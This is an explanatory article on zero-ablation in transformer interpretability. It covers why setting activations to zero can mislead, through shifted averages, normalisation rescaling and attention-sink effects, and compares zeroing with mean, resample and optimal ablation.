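# Zero-ablation in transformer interpretability: what setting activations to zero measures, and how it can mislead

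## What is zero-ablation, and what is it used to show?

Zero-ablation is an experiment on a trained neural network. A researcher runs the network on some input, sets one part of its internal activity to zero, lets the rest of the computation continue, and compares the result with an untouched run. If the network does worse, researchers usually conclude that the zeroed part contributed to the task. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, call it a "classic form of causal attribution".

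Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture of ChatGPT, Claude and other current language models. The meaning of a zero activation in a transformer depends on how the transformer's parts pass information to one another.

### From a token to a prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At the last token of "The capital of France is", the model starts from the token's embedding, a learned vector of fixed length d, often a few thousand numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector of d numbers to which every later part of the model adds its output. Each position in the text has its own residual stream.

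A transformer layer contains an attention module and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). With h for the stream as it enters the layer, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the layer's effect in two steps:

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention modules and MLP blocks only add to the residual stream, so after the last layer the stream equals the embedding plus all of their outputs. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes that the stream is the only channel through which components in different layers and at different positions affect one another.

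The two equations leave out normalisation, which in most current models rescales the copy of the stream that each module receives. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the d numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. (A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.) Before the learned scale and shift, (6, 2, −2, −6) and (3, 1, −1, −3) both become roughly (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34), which keeps the proportions among the numbers but not their overall size.

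Attention modules move information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head's result is the weighted average of the value vectors, a vector typically 64 or 128 numbers long. The module then concatenates the results of all its heads and multiplies them by one shared matrix, the output projection, to get a vector of length d. Because matrix multiplication is linear, this vector is a sum with one term per head, and each term is what that head adds to the stream.

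The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to length d. Each number in the longer list is a neuron.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a final matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary held only two tokens, with logits 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12.

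### Scoring the prediction

To measure an ablation's effect, we compare a score before and after it. One such score is a token's log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.5 to 0.25, its log-probability falls from −0.69 to −1.39.

Loss is the average negative log-probability a model assigns to the tokens that actually come next in a text. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the individual losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the average is 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 4. A model that always spread its probability evenly over four tokens, including the correct one, would have the same perplexity.

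Loss and perplexity on ordinary text measure general language ability, while accuracy on a set of questions, or the log-probability of the right answer, measures performance on one task. Many ablation studies report only the task score, which causes much of the trouble with the method.

### The intervention and its levels

The notation for zeroing an activation a is do(a := 0). It comes from the theory of causal inference, where "do" marks a value that somebody imposed on a system from outside. The weights of the model stay as they were, and everything that depends on a takes its new value from the zero. Barez and colleagues define the effect of an intervention as performance before minus performance after, averaged over a set of inputs:

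effect = average of [ M(x) − M(x with do(a := 0)) ]

M can be any score for which higher is better. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses accuracy. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses the log-probability of the correct answer, so if ablation lowered the probability of "Paris" from 0.5 to 0.25, the effect would be 0.69. If loss or perplexity is used instead, the sign of the effect flips because higher is worse.

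The component, meaning the part that the researcher ablates, can be large or small.

| Component | What becomes zero | What the rest of the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | The head's result, before the output projection | The stream without that head's term |
| MLP block | The block's output | The stream without the block's term |
| Layer | The attention output and the MLP output together | The stream exactly as it entered the layer |
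| Neuron | One number in the MLP block's longer list | The block's output without that neuron's share |
| Token position | A component's output at one position in the text | Normal activity elsewhere, until later attention heads spread the change |
| Direction | The part of a vector x that lies along a chosen unit vector v | x − (x·v)v, with everything at right angles to v intact |

The entry for a layer follows from the two equations above. If Attn(h) and MLP(h′) are both zero, then h″ = h, so zeroing both outputs amounts to skipping the layer. Setting the residual stream itself to zero at that point would also erase the embedding and everything that earlier layers had added.

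Direction-level ablation is common in concept erasure, which aims to remove a model's information about one concept. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) describes this ablation as projecting activations onto a subspace whose complement supposedly encodes the concept.

The number of components to test depends on the choice of level. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Treating every token position separately raises the number further. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind. Testing them individually would take one forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) per pair.

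Zero-ablating even a single head is easy to get wrong. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes the correct procedure, which is to leave the queries, keys and softmax unchanged and replace the head's result with zeros before the output projection. An easy coding mistake is to zero a slice of the attention module's output after the projection, where each coordinate already mixes all the heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two versions on a copying task. The effects measured for individual heads were essentially uncorrelated between the versions (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

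### Necessity and sufficiency

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) states the standard inference. If the model does significantly worse without head h, then "h is obviously important", and if it does about as well, h is redundant given the rest of the model. When performance drops, many papers make the stronger claim that the component performs the task.

Zeroing a component most directly tests necessity, the claim that a behaviour fails when the component is gone. Sufficiency is the claim that the behaviour survives when everything except the chosen components is gone, so testing it requires ablating nearly the whole model. Barez and colleagues give a formula for each. Necessity is one minus the ratio of the score after ablation to the score before. Sufficiency is the score with only the chosen components active, divided by the original score. Suppose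 a model answers 80% of questions correctly, 20% when a group of heads is zeroed, and 8% when everything but that group is zeroed. The group's necessity is 0.75 and its sufficiency is 0.1, which means the model needs these heads but they cannot do the task alone.

A head can also be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. If two heads supply the same information, either may be enough, so ablating them one at a time has no visible effect. Kadem and Zheng (2026) say in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that current ablation methods mainly test necessity, and that a positive result does not show that a head fully explains a behaviour.

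Some researchers test sufficiency by transplanting activity instead. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* takes a head's output from a prompt that asks for a fact, inserts it into a run on a prompt that asks something else, and checks whether the probability of the fact rises. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) first uses such transplants to find heads that push a model towards step-by-step reasoning. It then zeroes those heads at every step of generation, because the transplants had not shown that the reasoning depends on the heads.

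Neither test shows how a component works. Geiger and colleagues point out that ablation studies are meant to determine whether a model uses a concept and do not show how the model uses it.

### From lesions to induction heads

Neuroscientists used this reasoning long before transformers existed. In a lesion study, they examine the effects of damage to one brain region, and if some behaviour suffers, they infer that the region is involved in producing it. Geiger and colleagues present ablation as the same procedure applied to a neural network.

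Michel and colleagues applied zero-ablation to attention heads in 2019 to find out how many heads a model needs. They multiplied each head's output by one to keep it or zero to remove it, and tested two models: an English-to-French translation model, and BERT, an early language model from Google that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder (the half that processes the English sentence), only 8 changed translation quality significantly when zeroed, and 4 of those 8 made it better. Those 4 heads don't fit a simple reading of the method, in which a component either helps or does nothing. The researchers then removed heads in bulk, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm, but performance dropped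 sharply after that.

Three years later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used zero-ablation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to support their hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it, so if a text contains "A B" and later "A", the head makes "B" more likely to come next. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They compared ablation to gene knockouts in biology and distinguished two forms of it. Full ablation replaces a head's output with zeros and reruns all later computations. Pattern-preserving ablation, which they used for their published results, also holds all attention weights at their values from an untouched run, so zeroing a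 head can change what later heads pass on but not which positions they draw from.

In small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues called the same evidence only suggestive for small models with MLP blocks, and they did not ablate their largest models because of the cost. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later zeroed the 1% and 3% of heads with the strongest induction behaviour in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and compared the results with zeroing random heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) narrows the conclusion, using averages instead of zeros to replace head outputs. It finds that induction heads matter more for the kind of loss difference that Olsson and colleagues measured, while function-vector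 heads, which carry a summary of the task, matter more for performance on tasks that the prompt explains through a few examples.

These are early results, but researchers still routinely use the method. Li and Subramani's main experiments rely on it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) zeroes up to half of a model's attention heads to study everyday reasoning, and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the method to induction heads again.

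Setting a head's output to zero may damage the model in ways that don't reflect what the head does. Later components were trained with the values the head normally supplies, so a zero may be off-distribution, meaning unlike the activations the network produced in training. Olsson and colleagues raised the possibility in a footnote that ablating a head might "break" neurons in an MLP block by shifting their effective bias, even if the head has no meaningful role.

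The other worry is that the harm may be real but not specific to the task. If ablation removes something every task depends on, the model will fail the task under study too. When Li and Subramani zeroed the heads and MLP blocks they identified for one task, accuracy on a different task fell by about as much as when they zeroed that task's own components. General damage can even raise a task score. Olsson and colleagues noticed that ablating most of the heads that were not induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. They attributed this to the damage making ordinary prediction worse, which left more tokens for the model to get right through in-context learning.

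## What does the change after zeroing actually measure?

The output of an attention head or MLP block usually has a part that stays the same on every input and a part that changes with the text. Only the changing part can carry information about the text, but later components may depend on the constant part too. Zeroing removes both, so the change in score mixes the effects of losing each part.

### The average and the variation

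In a study of attention heads in reasoning models, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write this split as

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

A component's output on input x can be written as a(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is its average output over a chosen set of inputs and δ(x) is the difference from that average on x. Over the whole set, δ(x) averages to zero. Zero-ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation replaces the output with μ and so removes only δ(x).

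The size of each effect is easy to work out if the reader (any later computation that uses the output) is linear. Take the simplest case, a reader that passes the output on unchanged, and measure the harm as the squared distance between the replacement value v and the original output:

‖v − a(x)‖² = ‖v − μ‖² + ‖δ(x)‖² − 2(v − μ)·δ(x)

If v does not depend on x, the last term averages to zero, because δ(x) does. With Var for the average of ‖δ(x)‖², which is the variance of the output, the expected error is ‖v − μ‖² + Var. The three common replacement values then give:

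- zero (v = 0): ‖μ‖² + Var
- the mean (v = μ): Var, the lowest error any constant can achieve
- a resampled value, the output on another random input: 2 Var, because the replacement varies around μ as much as the original does

If a reader applies weights W, the same formulas hold with Wμ and Wδ(x) in place of μ and δ(x), so any part of the average that W maps to zero adds nothing to the change. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that the mean is still the best constant replacement when the weights vary between inputs, provided they are independent of the component's output.

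The resampling result has a precedent in statistics. Permutation importance measures how much prediction error rises after shuffling one input variable across the data. For a model that sums separate contributions from its variables, *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) shows that this importance equals the variance of the variable's contribution, up to a factor of 2.

Suppose a component outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, for an average of 10. Zeroing it gives a squared error of 81 or 121, which averages to 101. Replacing it with the mean always gives a squared error of 1. A resampled value is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its squared error averages 2. Of the 101 units of error from zeroing, only 1 comes from losing information about the input, and the other 100 come from removing a constant.

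If μ is close to zero, zero-ablation and mean ablation should agree. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared the two in seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they ablated the 1% of residual-stream coordinates that responded most strongly to it, and measured the fall in accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In five of the models, where the average activation was about 0.0001 or smaller, the correlation between the falls under the two methods was 0.988 to 0.999. It was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, where the averages were often far from zero.

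This is weaker support than it looks, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a single average over all coordinates in all layers, which was practically zero in those five models. Either method would therefore have removed a coordinate's own average, even a large one.

### How far zero is from normal values

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to say how extreme a replacement value is. They used pairs of statements that differ in one detail, which makes one true and the other false, and studied neurons whose activations help the model tell them apart. If the two activations in a pair have midpoint m, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original one, a replacement value v has the dose

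λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The original activation has dose +1, the partner's has dose −1, and the midpoint has dose 0. Zero has dose 2m/Δ, so it is neutral between the two statements only when the midpoint is zero. Ahmad and colleagues found that the midpoint is rarely zero for neurons specialised in the task.

In the 9-or-11 example, zero has a dose of +10 when the original output is 9, and −10 when it is 11. Suppose low values signal one answer to the component that reads this output, and high values signal the other. After zeroing, that component receives the signal for the "low" answer on every input, at ten times the normal strength.

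### Where the linear calculation fails

The 1% figure is based on the assumption that the reader responds linearly from 9 or 11 down to zero. Transformers contain softmaxes, normalisation and nonlinear neurons, so this will often be false.

Ahmad and colleagues tested how far linearity extends in four models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They moved the activations of the important neurons in steps, from the original value to the partner's and beyond, and measured how the contributions of later components changed. The response was nearly linear between doses +1 and −1. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two others to within a median of 9% of each component's range. Past −1 the response levelled off. If a later component's response levels off like this, a dose of ten would do much less harm than the formula implies. The share of the harm from lost information would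 then be higher than 1%, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much higher.

Linearity also fails when a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured this by changing a head's output once while the rest of the model ran on the original prompt and again while the rest ran on an altered prompt. They call the difference between the two effects the interaction. It is zero if the later layers are affine (linear apart from an added constant) over the relevant range. Otherwise, its largest possible size grows with the distance between the original and replacement activations.

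One of their test tasks was indirect object identification, in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". In GPT-2 medium, when the altered prompt used unrelated names, the rank correlation between the two measurements of the heads was 0.15. It was 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task, where the prompts differed in a single word. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took their replacement values from other prompts instead of using zeros, but their result suggests that simple additive accounts are least reliable for large changes, and zeroing a component with a large average is a large change.

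A nonlinear reader can reverse the ranking of the three replacements. Suppose the reader computes (a − 10)². The result is 1 whether the component outputs 9 or 11, so the component carries no information for this reader, and resampling its output causes no error. Replacing the output with its mean, 10, gives 0 instead of 1, a squared error of 1. Replacing it with zero gives 100, a squared error of 9,801.

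Setting units to zero can also do less damage than setting them to their means, which the linear formula doesn't allow. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) ablated increasing numbers of units in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that zeroing was significantly less damaging.

The measured change also depends on the choice of score. Squared distance from the original output can't be negative, and neither can the loss that Li and Janson use, which compares the ablated model's predictions with those of the intact model. But accuracy on the correct answers can rise after an ablation, just as translation quality rose when Michel and colleagues zeroed certain heads.

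### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson describe the two sources of harm without assuming a linear reader. Deletion is the harm from losing information about the input that the model would have used, and spoofing is the harm from false information that the replacement value puts in its place.

Spoofing takes two forms. In one, the replacement makes the model process the input as if it were a different input. In the other, the replacement conflicts with the outputs of the remaining components. This gives the model a combination of signals that did not occur in training, so later activations may become incoherent.

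Li and Janson illustrate the first form with a classifier that has two inputs and two labels, and relies entirely on one component to choose between the labels. Without that component's information, the best prediction would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. (If that probability were 0.99, the loss would be 4.6.) Both interventions remove the information about which input is present, but the second also supplies a wrong answer.

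Research on variable importance gives an example of the second form. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) trained several kinds of model on simulated data in which five variables were equally important and two of them were strongly correlated. Shuffling one of the correlated pair produces combinations that hardly ever occur in the data. For neural networks and random forests, shuffling ranked the two correlated variables above the other three, and often above a variable with a larger true effect, because these models had learned almost nothing about how to handle the unfamiliar combinations. The ranking was correct for linear models, which have the same slope everywhere.

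Spoofing and being off-distribution are separate problems. Li and Janson point out that the activations inside a network nearly determine one another, so a neuron's value can usually be recovered from others in its layer. Changing only one component therefore almost always produces an unfamiliar combination of activations. This does no harm if later computation handles the replacement and the original in the same way. Checking that a replacement value looks normal is also not enough to rule out spoofing, because a resampled activation is a value the component does produce, yet it can carry false information about the current input.

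Zero may be far from anything the component normally outputs. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that a zero can "convey a strong idiosyncratic signal" to whatever receives it. It prefers the mean as a model of missing information, since the mean is the most general estimate of the withheld value. Li and Subramani also acknowledge that zero is an arbitrary value and not inherently neutral.

### Why one score cannot separate them

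Zero, the mean and a resampled value do not depend on the current input, so replacing a component's activation with any of them deletes everything the component conveyed about that input. Li and Janson call methods with this property total ablation. Because all three delete the same information, any difference between their scores has to come from spoofing.

In the linear case, deletion costs Var. The extra ‖μ‖² from zeroing is spoofing, and so is the extra Var from resampling. But a zero-ablation experiment reports only the total, and very different components can have the same total:

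| Component's output | Error with zero | Error with the mean | Error with a resampled value | Share of the zero-ablation error due to deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10.05 | 101 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 9 or 11, equally often | 101 | 1 | 2 | About 1% |
| −10.05 or 10.05, equally often | 101 | 101 | 202 | 100% |

A researcher who only zeroed these components would conclude that they matter equally, even though the first carries no information about the input and the third contributes only such information.

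More test inputs would only make the estimate of 101 more precise, but trying a second replacement value does help. If another total ablation does much less damage than zeroing, the difference must be spoofing. Li and Janson build on this by searching for the constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. On the indirect object task, this constant did only 11% as much damage as zero for the median component of GPT-2 small.

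The same reasoning makes a small effect easier to interpret than a large one. The least harmful constant can't do more damage than zero. So if zeroing a component barely changes the model's predictions, the model can work without that component's information on those inputs, perhaps because other components supply it too.

### Is the average part of what the component contributes?

A defender of zero-ablation can object that μ comes from the component just as much as δ(x) does. If a head adds the same vector to the stream on every input, and later layers depend on that vector, then the head is useful. Deleting the head would delete the vector too. On this view, mean ablation understates the component's importance because it leaves part of the component's contribution in place.

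The objection is right when the question is how the model would perform with the component switched off and nothing in its place. The measured effect should then include the loss of μ. Park and colleagues ask this question about their reasoning heads, and say that zero-ablation and mean ablation "probe different notions of importance".

Interpretability researchers more often want to know what information a component supplies, such as whether a particular head retrieves the capital of France. μ can't supply that information. If a head adds the same vector whether the prompt asks about France or Italy, that vector can't be what makes the model answer "Paris" to one and "Rome" to the other. In the 9-or-11 example, the answer to the first question is 101 and the answer to the second is 1, so it is a mistake to report 101 as the answer to the second.

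Even answering the first question doesn't always require setting activations to zero. An engineer could delete the component's computation and add μ to the model as a fixed bias. The component would then pass on no information about the input, but later layers would still receive the constant they depend on. Li and Janson describe similar pruning methods, which shrink a block's output scale to zero and leave a trained constant behind.

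On the second question, the defender rightly points out that μ depends on which inputs are averaged. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve information that is constant across them. This helps when studying a narrow task without also disrupting general grammar processing, but it can hide information that matters. Suppose a component outputs 9 on English text and 11 on French text, and every test prompt is in French. Then μ is 11, δ(x) is zero for every prompt, and mean ablation has no effect, even though the component identifies the language.

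Zeroing the component does produce an error of 121 on the French prompts. But the error would be the same if the component output 11 in every language, so it isn't evidence that the component identifies French. A better remedy is to replace the output with its average over both languages, which is 10. The error on the French prompts is then 1, which measures the effect of removing information about the language.

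## Why is the zero vector not neutral in a residual stream?

Each component of a transformer only adds its output to the residual stream, so if a head outputs a zero vector, the stream is exactly what it would be if the head did not exist. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) use this in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* to shrink a model to the parts that one task needs. They can delete the weights of a zero-ablated component without changing the ablated model's output.

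Zeroing activations also appears harmless in some experiments. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) zeroes the outputs of whole layers in a Mamba model, a language model with a residual stream but no attention. The researchers repeatedly removed whichever layer lowered accuracy least when zeroed, and could remove about half of the layers with little effect on the indirect object task. They found the same robustness in GPT-2 small. But the Mamba model could not do the task if either layer 0 (the first) or layer 39 was removed.

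Adding the zero vector to a residual stream leaves the sum unchanged, but replacing a component's output with zero removes a term from that sum. This is not neutral for the later components that use the sum, because their weights were trained on streams in which no term was missing.

### A missing term shifts every later input

Let s(x) be the sum that a later component normally receives, and suppose a researcher zeroes one earlier component, whose output is a(x) = μ + δ(x) as before. Leaving aside any change in the components in between, the later component now receives

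s(x) − μ − δ(x)

The average input therefore moves by −μ. If the later component multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias b, it now computes

W(s(x) − μ − δ(x)) + b = W(s(x) − δ(x)) + (b − Wμ)

Removing the average μ has the same effect as changing the bias from b to b − Wμ. The model learned a value of b that worked with μ present, and nothing adjusts b to compensate after the ablation.

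In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the heads that GPT-2 small uses for the indirect object task. They decided against zero-ablation because it gave noisy results and because, they suggest, later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as "an implicit bias term". They did not test whether this reliance caused the noise.

Zeroing one head can change the input to many later components. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP block. The output of a head in the first layer is part of the input to all 12 MLP blocks, the 132 heads in later layers, and the final step that produces the logits. Zeroing that head removes the same vector from all 145 inputs.

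*Circuit Breaking* uses a narrower intervention, which removes one component's term from the input of a single later component and leaves it in the inputs of all the others. GPT-2 small has 11,611 such connections. The researchers zeroed 12 of them to make the model produce less toxic text, and its loss on ordinary text rose only from 4.264 to 4.280. They had chosen those 12 with a procedure that penalised worse performance on ordinary text, so zeroing 12 random connections might raise the loss more.

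### Normalisation rescales what remains

RMSNorm divides the stream by its root mean square, which equals the stream's length divided by √d. The normalised copy therefore always has length √d (before the learned scale), whatever the stream's length. If one part of the stream disappears, RMSNorm scales up the other parts to keep the same total length.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stream is the sum of two perpendicular parts of lengths 12 and 5. Its total length is √(144 + 25) = 13, so the smaller part has length (5/13)√d in the normalised copy. If a researcher zeroes the larger part, the total length drops to 5, and the smaller part now has length (5/5)√d. It is 13/5 = 2.6 times larger, although the output of the component that produced it has not changed. LayerNorm gives the same factor if the coordinates of each part average to zero.

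If the larger part is the same on every input, it equals its mean, so replacing it with its mean changes nothing. The larger part carried no information about the text, so the 2.6-fold increase comes entirely from spoofing.

Zeroing the smaller part would have enlarged the larger one by only 13/12, or about 8%. In general, if a is the ablated part and r is the rest of the stream, zeroing a multiplies r in the normalised copy by

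‖r + a‖ / ‖r‖

The factor can also be below one. If r has length 10 and a has length 4 in the opposite direction, the intact stream has length 6. Zeroing a raises the length to 10, so after normalization r is only 60% of its normal size.

Real heads usually make up a much smaller part of the stream than the head in the first example. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) zeroed a head in the last layer of the language model Pythia-160M. This shortened the stream by about 5%, so everything else in the normalised copy would be about 5% larger.

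Rushing and Nanda also compared replacement values for another head in that layer, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the correct answer. Zeroing the head made normalisation enlarge the rest of the stream on all of these tokens. Mean ablation did so on 98.75% of them and resample ablation on 90.66%, so the direction of the effect is not specific to zeroing. They conclude that zeroing changes the stream's length most, but for one head in GPT-2 small the three methods rescaled the stream by similar amounts.

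Even a small scaling factor can matter after the last layer, because the model computes its logits from the normalised stream. If the logits of two tokens differ by 10, scaling the normalised stream up by 2% widens the gap by 0.2. This multiplies the odds in favour of the likelier token by about 1.22, even though the scaling adds no information about the text.

Zero-ablation can reverse the apparent role of a head. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found cases where a last-layer head raised the logit of the correct token, yet zeroing the head raised that logit further. Attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer of this model, so no other head or MLP receives the output of a last-layer head. Only the final normalisation could have caused the increase. A researcher who looked only at the change in the logit would conclude that the head had been hurting the prediction.

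Rushing and Nanda treat this rescaling as one source of self-repair, in which later computation partly offsets an ablation. They suggest either avoiding zero-ablation or freezing the normalisation, which means dividing by the value from the intact run. In the example with lengths 12 and 5, a researcher would still divide by the value for a length of 13, so the smaller part would keep its normal size. But freezing doesn't restore μ, so later inputs are still shifted.

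### A zeroed token still takes attention

If a researcher zeroes the whole residual stream at one position just before an attention module, the token at that position is still included in the softmax, so the module does not behave as if the token were absent from the text.

In an attention module with RMSNorm and no bias terms, a token whose vector is set to zero still receives attention. RMSNorm maps the zero vector to itself, since a small constant in the formula prevents division by zero. The token's key is therefore zero, and its score is zero for every query. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, so a score of zero contributes e⁰ = 1 rather than 0. A token gets no attention only if its score is minus infinity, which is how models block attention to later tokens.

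As an illustration, suppose that nine other tokens each have a score of −3. Each counts as e⁻³ ≈ 0.050, for a total of 0.448. The zeroed token gets

1 / (1 + 0.448) ≈ 69%

of the attention. Its value vector is zero too, so it contributes nothing to the weighted average. The head's result is only 31% as large as it would be if the nine tokens were the whole text. Blocking attention to the token would have left all of the attention for those nine.

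Negative scores of this kind do occur. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that many average scores are negative in the middle and later layers of LLaMA2-7B and similar models, while a few tokens, usually including the first, have slightly positive scores and attract most of the attention. The 69% is therefore too high for a typical head in these models. Adding one such token with a score of 1 to the nine lowers the zeroed token's share to 24%.

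The result depends on the absolute level of the scores. If the nine tokens scored +3 instead of −3, the zeroed token would get only 0.6% of the attention. In an intact model this level makes no difference, because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) proves that this is no longer true once one entry in the softmax has its score fixed at zero. Lowering all the other scores then moves attention to the fixed entry. So a head can work normally with scores around −3 or +3, but zeroing a token will affect it very differently in the two cases.

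#### When training includes a zero entry

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian et al., 2023) points out that a token with a zero key and a zero value has the same effect as adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax. *Attention Is Off By One* (Miller, 2023) had proposed this change as a correction to the standard attention formula, to allow a head to output almost nothing when no token is relevant. Zeroing a token's residual stream imposes the modified formula on a model trained with the standard one.

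The modified formula does not harm a model trained with it. Xiao and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models, one with each formula. When they tested the models with a limited window of recent tokens plus the first four tokens of the text, perplexity was 18.01 with the extra 1 and 18.05 without it. So, at least in this case, zero causes trouble because the model was not trained with it.

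Some current models have a similar entry built in. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head in these models has a learned bias in the softmax denominator, which lets it pay no attention to any token. Zeroing a token should disrupt such a head less. Suppose all ten tokens originally score −3. In a standard head, zeroing one of them reduces the total attention on the other nine from 90% to 31%. If the learned bias adds 1 to the denominator, their total falls from 30% to 18%, a smaller proportional loss.

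Ordinary models often learn a substitute for this entry during training. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but have value vectors close to zero. The first token of a text is a common example. A zeroed token can work like an additional sink at a position that would normally hold a word.

Blocking attention to a token imitates its absence better than zeroing its activations, but it can also disrupt the model. When Xiao and colleagues let Llama-2-13B attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a long book, its perplexity was 5,158. Perplexity was 5.40 when they let it attend to the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, and 5.60 when they replaced those first four with line breaks. The model's performance therefore depended on having tokens at the start of the text to attend to, but little on what those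 tokens were.

#### What biases change

If the stream is zero and the model uses LayerNorm, the module receives LayerNorm's learned shift, β. The module's weights then compute the token's key and value from β, so the token's attention score can be positive or negative, and its value is usually not zero. Because β is fixed after training, the key and value are the same in every text. We can't tell whether the 69% example applies to such a model without knowing β and the weights.

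A key bias, by contrast, doesn't change the zeroed token's share of attention in the example. It adds the same amount to a given query's score with every token, including the zeroed one, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the bias adds 2, the nine other tokens score −1, the zeroed token scores 2, and its share is still 69%. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, prove in general that key biases have no effect on attention. When they replaced the key biases of RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with random numbers between −5 and 5, its accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative stayed at 96.4%. Doing the same to the value biases reduced it to 49.1%.

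Zeroing the key itself, however, has a different effect from zeroing the stream. If the researcher zeroes the key after the module has added the bias, that token alone loses the bias. In the last example, its score becomes 0 while the others stay at −1, and its share falls from 69% to 23%. The ablation result then depends on the bias, which has no influence on the intact model.

A value bias is easier to deal with because the head's output contains it exactly once, both before and after the ablation. Every token's value vector includes the bias, even the zeroed token's, and the attention weights sum to one.

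The zeroed position also produces a query, which is zero if the model has no biases. A zero query gives every visible token the same score, so the head writes the average of their value vectors into the empty stream. A query bias can make the attention uneven. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds that removing the query biases from GPT-2 small greatly reduces attention to the first token. A zeroed position in that model may therefore attend mostly to the first token.

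### The shifts pass through nonlinear layers

Zero-ablating a component can shift a neuron's input enough to stop the neuron from passing on information unrelated to that component. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. One earlier component always supplies 4, another supplies a signal of either 0 or 2, and the neuron's bias is −5. The input is then −1 or 1, so the output is 0 or 1, and later layers can tell the two signals apart. Zero-ablating the first component changes the input to −5 or −3, so the output is 0 for both signals and later layers can no longer use it to distinguish them.

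Without the constant 4, the neuron's input is −5 or −3, and its output is 0 in both cases. The neuron has lost the signal even though the component that supplied it is intact. Olsson and colleagues worried about "breaking" neurons in this way. Most current models use smoother activation functions, but these are also nearly flat for strongly negative inputs.

The change then spreads from layer to layer. Let Δ be the difference between the ablated stream and the intact stream h as they enter a layer, and let F be everything the layer adds. After the layer, the difference is

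Δ + F(h + Δ) − F(h)

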